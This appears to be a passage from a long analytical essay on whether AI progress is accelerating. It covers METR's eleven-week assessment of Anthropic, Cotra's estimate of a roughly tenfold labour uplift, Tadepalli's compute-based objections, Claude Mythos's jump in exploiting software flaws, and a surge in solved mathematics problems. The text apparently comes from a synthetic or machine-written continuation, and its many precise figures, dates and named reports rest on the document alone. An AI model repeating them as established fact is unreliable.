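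Choices in the analysis also matter more now. METR (2026) explained in March that correcting a modelling mistake early in 2026 had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and of earlier models' horizons by less. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although the longest task in the test takes only 30 hours.

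AI still has room to improve on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but Newsroom America reports that the best designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. Nobody can yet say whether AI judgement has improved faster since 2024, because there is no long record to compare with.

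### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

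The main public evidence on whether the capability curve has steepened comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of the METR team reached a narrower conclusion, which covers only well-specified tasks. They thought that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at such tasks at about double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. They also wrote that they would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

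The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which is when such assumptions matter most. A slow period before October 2025 could also exaggerate the change. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than its measured pace in those months, the speed-up would be 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

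When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, close to the ratio of 19 to 14 points in the ECI comparison above. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered substantially in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly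 significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The public AECI scores give some independent support for a steeper curve, but the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the steepening rests almost entirely on METR's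 judgement.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These estimates all draw on Anthropic's internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

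### A steeper slope or a jump at Mythos

METR's data also bear on whether Anthropic's progress was smooth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after. He argues that scores from newer, unreleased models rule this out because they kept rising faster than the old trend.

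A jump and a steeper slope can occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If researchers needed ten weeks to use Mythos well enough for it to affect their work, the later slope is 1.69 times as steep. The old slope was not a ceiling under either reading, but in dprkay's version part of the year's gain came with one model.

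Mythos may have been ahead of the trend because it was large. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times the size. METR's finding on training compute does not fully rule this out. A company can put an unusual amount of computing power into one model while its total computing power grows at the same rate as before, and that produces a jump in capability without changing the long-run trend.

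Todd estimated that Mythos made roughly six months of progress on AECI in two months, which put it only four months ahead of schedule. Others placed the model on trend on Epoch AI's index, but a reader of Todd's post pointed out that they had only converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. In the spring, Todd thought the most likely explanation for the step was chance or an unusually large training run. The unreleased models measured since then make chance less likely.

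### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this larger speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total pace. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
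2. Algorithmic research needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on trend, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore takes more labour than reaching it did, and Cotra settles on roughly 10 times.

Cotra compares this uplift to every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from their best internal model at about 12 times in October, close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

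The second step assumes that labour and computing power substitute fairly well, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ were 0.5 and the two had equal weights, adding labour could at most double the speed of research, so AI labour alone could not have made algorithms advance 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right to attribute the speed-up to AI, σ is probably well above 0.5. If σ is as low as 0.5, something else must have contributed.

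The third step depends on the returns to research, r. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and then advanced 2.5 times as fast for six months. The required labour uplift begins at 2.5², or about 6. After six months, efficiency is 2.3 times as high as it would have been, and new ideas are harder to find. Under the growth equation given earlier, with no duplicated work, the required uplift is then about 11 if r is 3, 15 if r is 1.89 (Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models), and 32 if r is 1. Cotra's figure therefore holds only if returns are high or the acceleration began recently. An uplift of 32 is far above even what the staff reported, so a low r would also mean that AI labour was not the only cause of the acceleration.

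Cotra then considers how this speedup could compound. If researchers can now do in a month what used to take a year, they will build better AI sooner, which will shorten the time again. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This supports the extrapolation, but outsiders cannot examine METR's reasons. Cotra's own argument also contains a possible bottleneck, since the extrapolation holds only while faster thinking compensates for experiments that do not speed up.

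### Tadepalli's replies

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within three weeks. His main objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, so Tadepalli thinks it would be very strange if Anthropic had not done so.

He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

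software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With twice as much experiment compute as under the old trend, software progress becomes 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. The overall pace rises less, to 1.24 times, because training compute also contributes to capability. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that if experiment compute grew in proportion to AI's help, AI caused less than half of the acceleration. Applied to METR's estimate of 1.9, that would mean AI alone made progress less than 1.45 times as fast.

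This objection changes the explanation for the measured slope but not the slope itself. It is also an inference from Anthropic's incentives, since no public figures show how much compute the company used for experiments. Extra chips were probably hard to get. Todd reported that the price of renting them rose by 30 per cent in four months, after years of falling by about that much annually. The rise is consistent with companies competing for more computing power, but it also made above-trend growth in compute expensive. Still, if Tadepalli is right, extra chips caused part of the speed-up at Anthropic, so the speed-up is weak evidence for a software-only intelligence explosion.

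Tadepalli also finds the staff polls implausible. He earlier used an uplift of 7 instead of 12, and now thinks even 7 is too high. In Greenblatt's model, sevenfold labour makes software progress 2.9 times as fast, and losing 91 per cent of experiment compute would slow it by the same factor. On these figures, Anthropic should prefer losing 91 per cent of that compute, or 98 per cent of its researchers, to losing access to frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that the staff would agree. Much of the strangeness may come from applying a simple formula to such extreme cuts, because nobody has tested whether it holds with 2 per cent of the researchers.

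OpenAI asked its researchers a more moderate version of this question. The median respondent would give up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace by only 10 to 12 per cent. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

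The survey's baseline is GPT-5.2, which could already do useful work, so it measures what AI has added since then rather than AI's total contribution. It also covers a different company, and Anthropic may have gained more.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. If AI's help were decisive, a company with better internal models should pull further ahead. In spring 2026, Google's public models were far behind Mythos Preview and OpenAI's best, but by November its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon were competitive on benchmarks. Google's published results on automating research resemble OpenAI's more than they resemble METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli admits that Google may still be behind on unreleased models. A follower can also catch up by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, so Google's recovery is only modest evidence against AI having a strong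 effect on progress at the leading companies.

### Other estimates of labour uplift

The disagreement would narrow if researchers measured output instead of asking people how much faster they felt. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast.

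| Evidence | Compared with | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff polls | Working without AI | 12× |
| Cotra's inference | Labour before AI's help | About 10× |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Coding before AI | Above 2× |
| METR's pilot | Working with Opus 4.6 | 1.8× |
| Tadepalli's reading of OpenAI's survey | Working with GPT-5.2 | About 1.3× |

Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

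The lower figures in the table do not directly contradict the higher ones, because the lower ones measure gains over models that were already useful. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported a median speed-up of 2 times from Opus 4.6. If that was accurate, a further gain of 1.8 times would bring the total to about 3.6. But Greenblatt thought the staff's later estimate of 4 times for Mythos should have been about 1.6, and in an earlier METR study, software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The pilot is better evidence than the polls because it measured results, though it covers only one task, which is easy to score.

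An uplift of 2 to 4 is too small to double overall progress in Cotra's calculation, which requires at least 4 at the start and more later. If the uplift was in that range, either experiment compute and hiring accounted for much of the acceleration, or Anthropic's true acceleration was closer to 1.4 than to 1.9.

### Mythos and software flaws

Hacking is the clearest candidate for a recent jump. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in this ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It was unclear how much Mythos had improved at finding flaws in practice.

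A seven-month discontinuity is small, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but this one was large enough to change how Anthropic released a model. If the ability had been growing as fast as METR's time horizon, seven months of progress would mean handling tasks three to five times as long.

A jump in one ability can produce a smaller gain in the whole task. An attacker who needs a new flaw must find it before exploiting it, so faster exploitation helps less when finding it takes most of the time. If a flaw is already public but its owner hasn't fixed it, the attacker only has to exploit it and benefits fully from the jump.

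Mythos is also poor evidence for the kind of missing piece Byrnes expects. It followed a series of similar models and was probably much larger than they were. Its lead shows that scaling up can produce several months' worth of progress in one release. Because the curve is made of separate releases, such jumps would sometimes appear even if the underlying method improved steadily.

### Discoveries in mathematics

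Benchmarks measure performance on prepared questions, which can become too easy. Counting discoveries avoids this problem. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for a change in the rate of discovery since language models arrived. Such counts depend on effort as well as ability, because they rise when more people or AI agents start looking.

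Most of the surge in mathematics came after that study. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year, so the new rate is at least 16 times the previous peak. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not simply resolving the conjectures that a counterexample could refute.

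AI was clearly not limited to what human mathematicians had already done, but the surge also took a great deal of computing. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026), which adds up to about a century of work for a single agent. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because agents can work in parallel, a computer can check a finished proof, and no laboratory work is needed. The same speed-up should not be expected in fields where experiments limit the pace of progress.

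The surge also shows how much a curve's shape depends on what it measures. Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score rose perhaps 1.4 times as fast as before, while the rate of solving famous problems rose at least 16-fold. The threshold effect described earlier in the ten-step task probably explains part of the difference. A proof with one bad step does not count as a solution, so a steady fall in errors can make many problems solvable at nearly the same time.

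The 32 solutions together equal more than 34 years of progress at the average earlier rate, so anyone who looked at the record only in June and December would see an enormous jump. But each solution adds just one problem to the total. The earlier rate averaged less than one a year, though at least one year had four. At that rate, a single solution is worth between one and nine years of progress, which is below the ten-year threshold. On this measure, progress in mathematics rose very steeply, but in many separate steps over months in which mathematicians could watch it happen.
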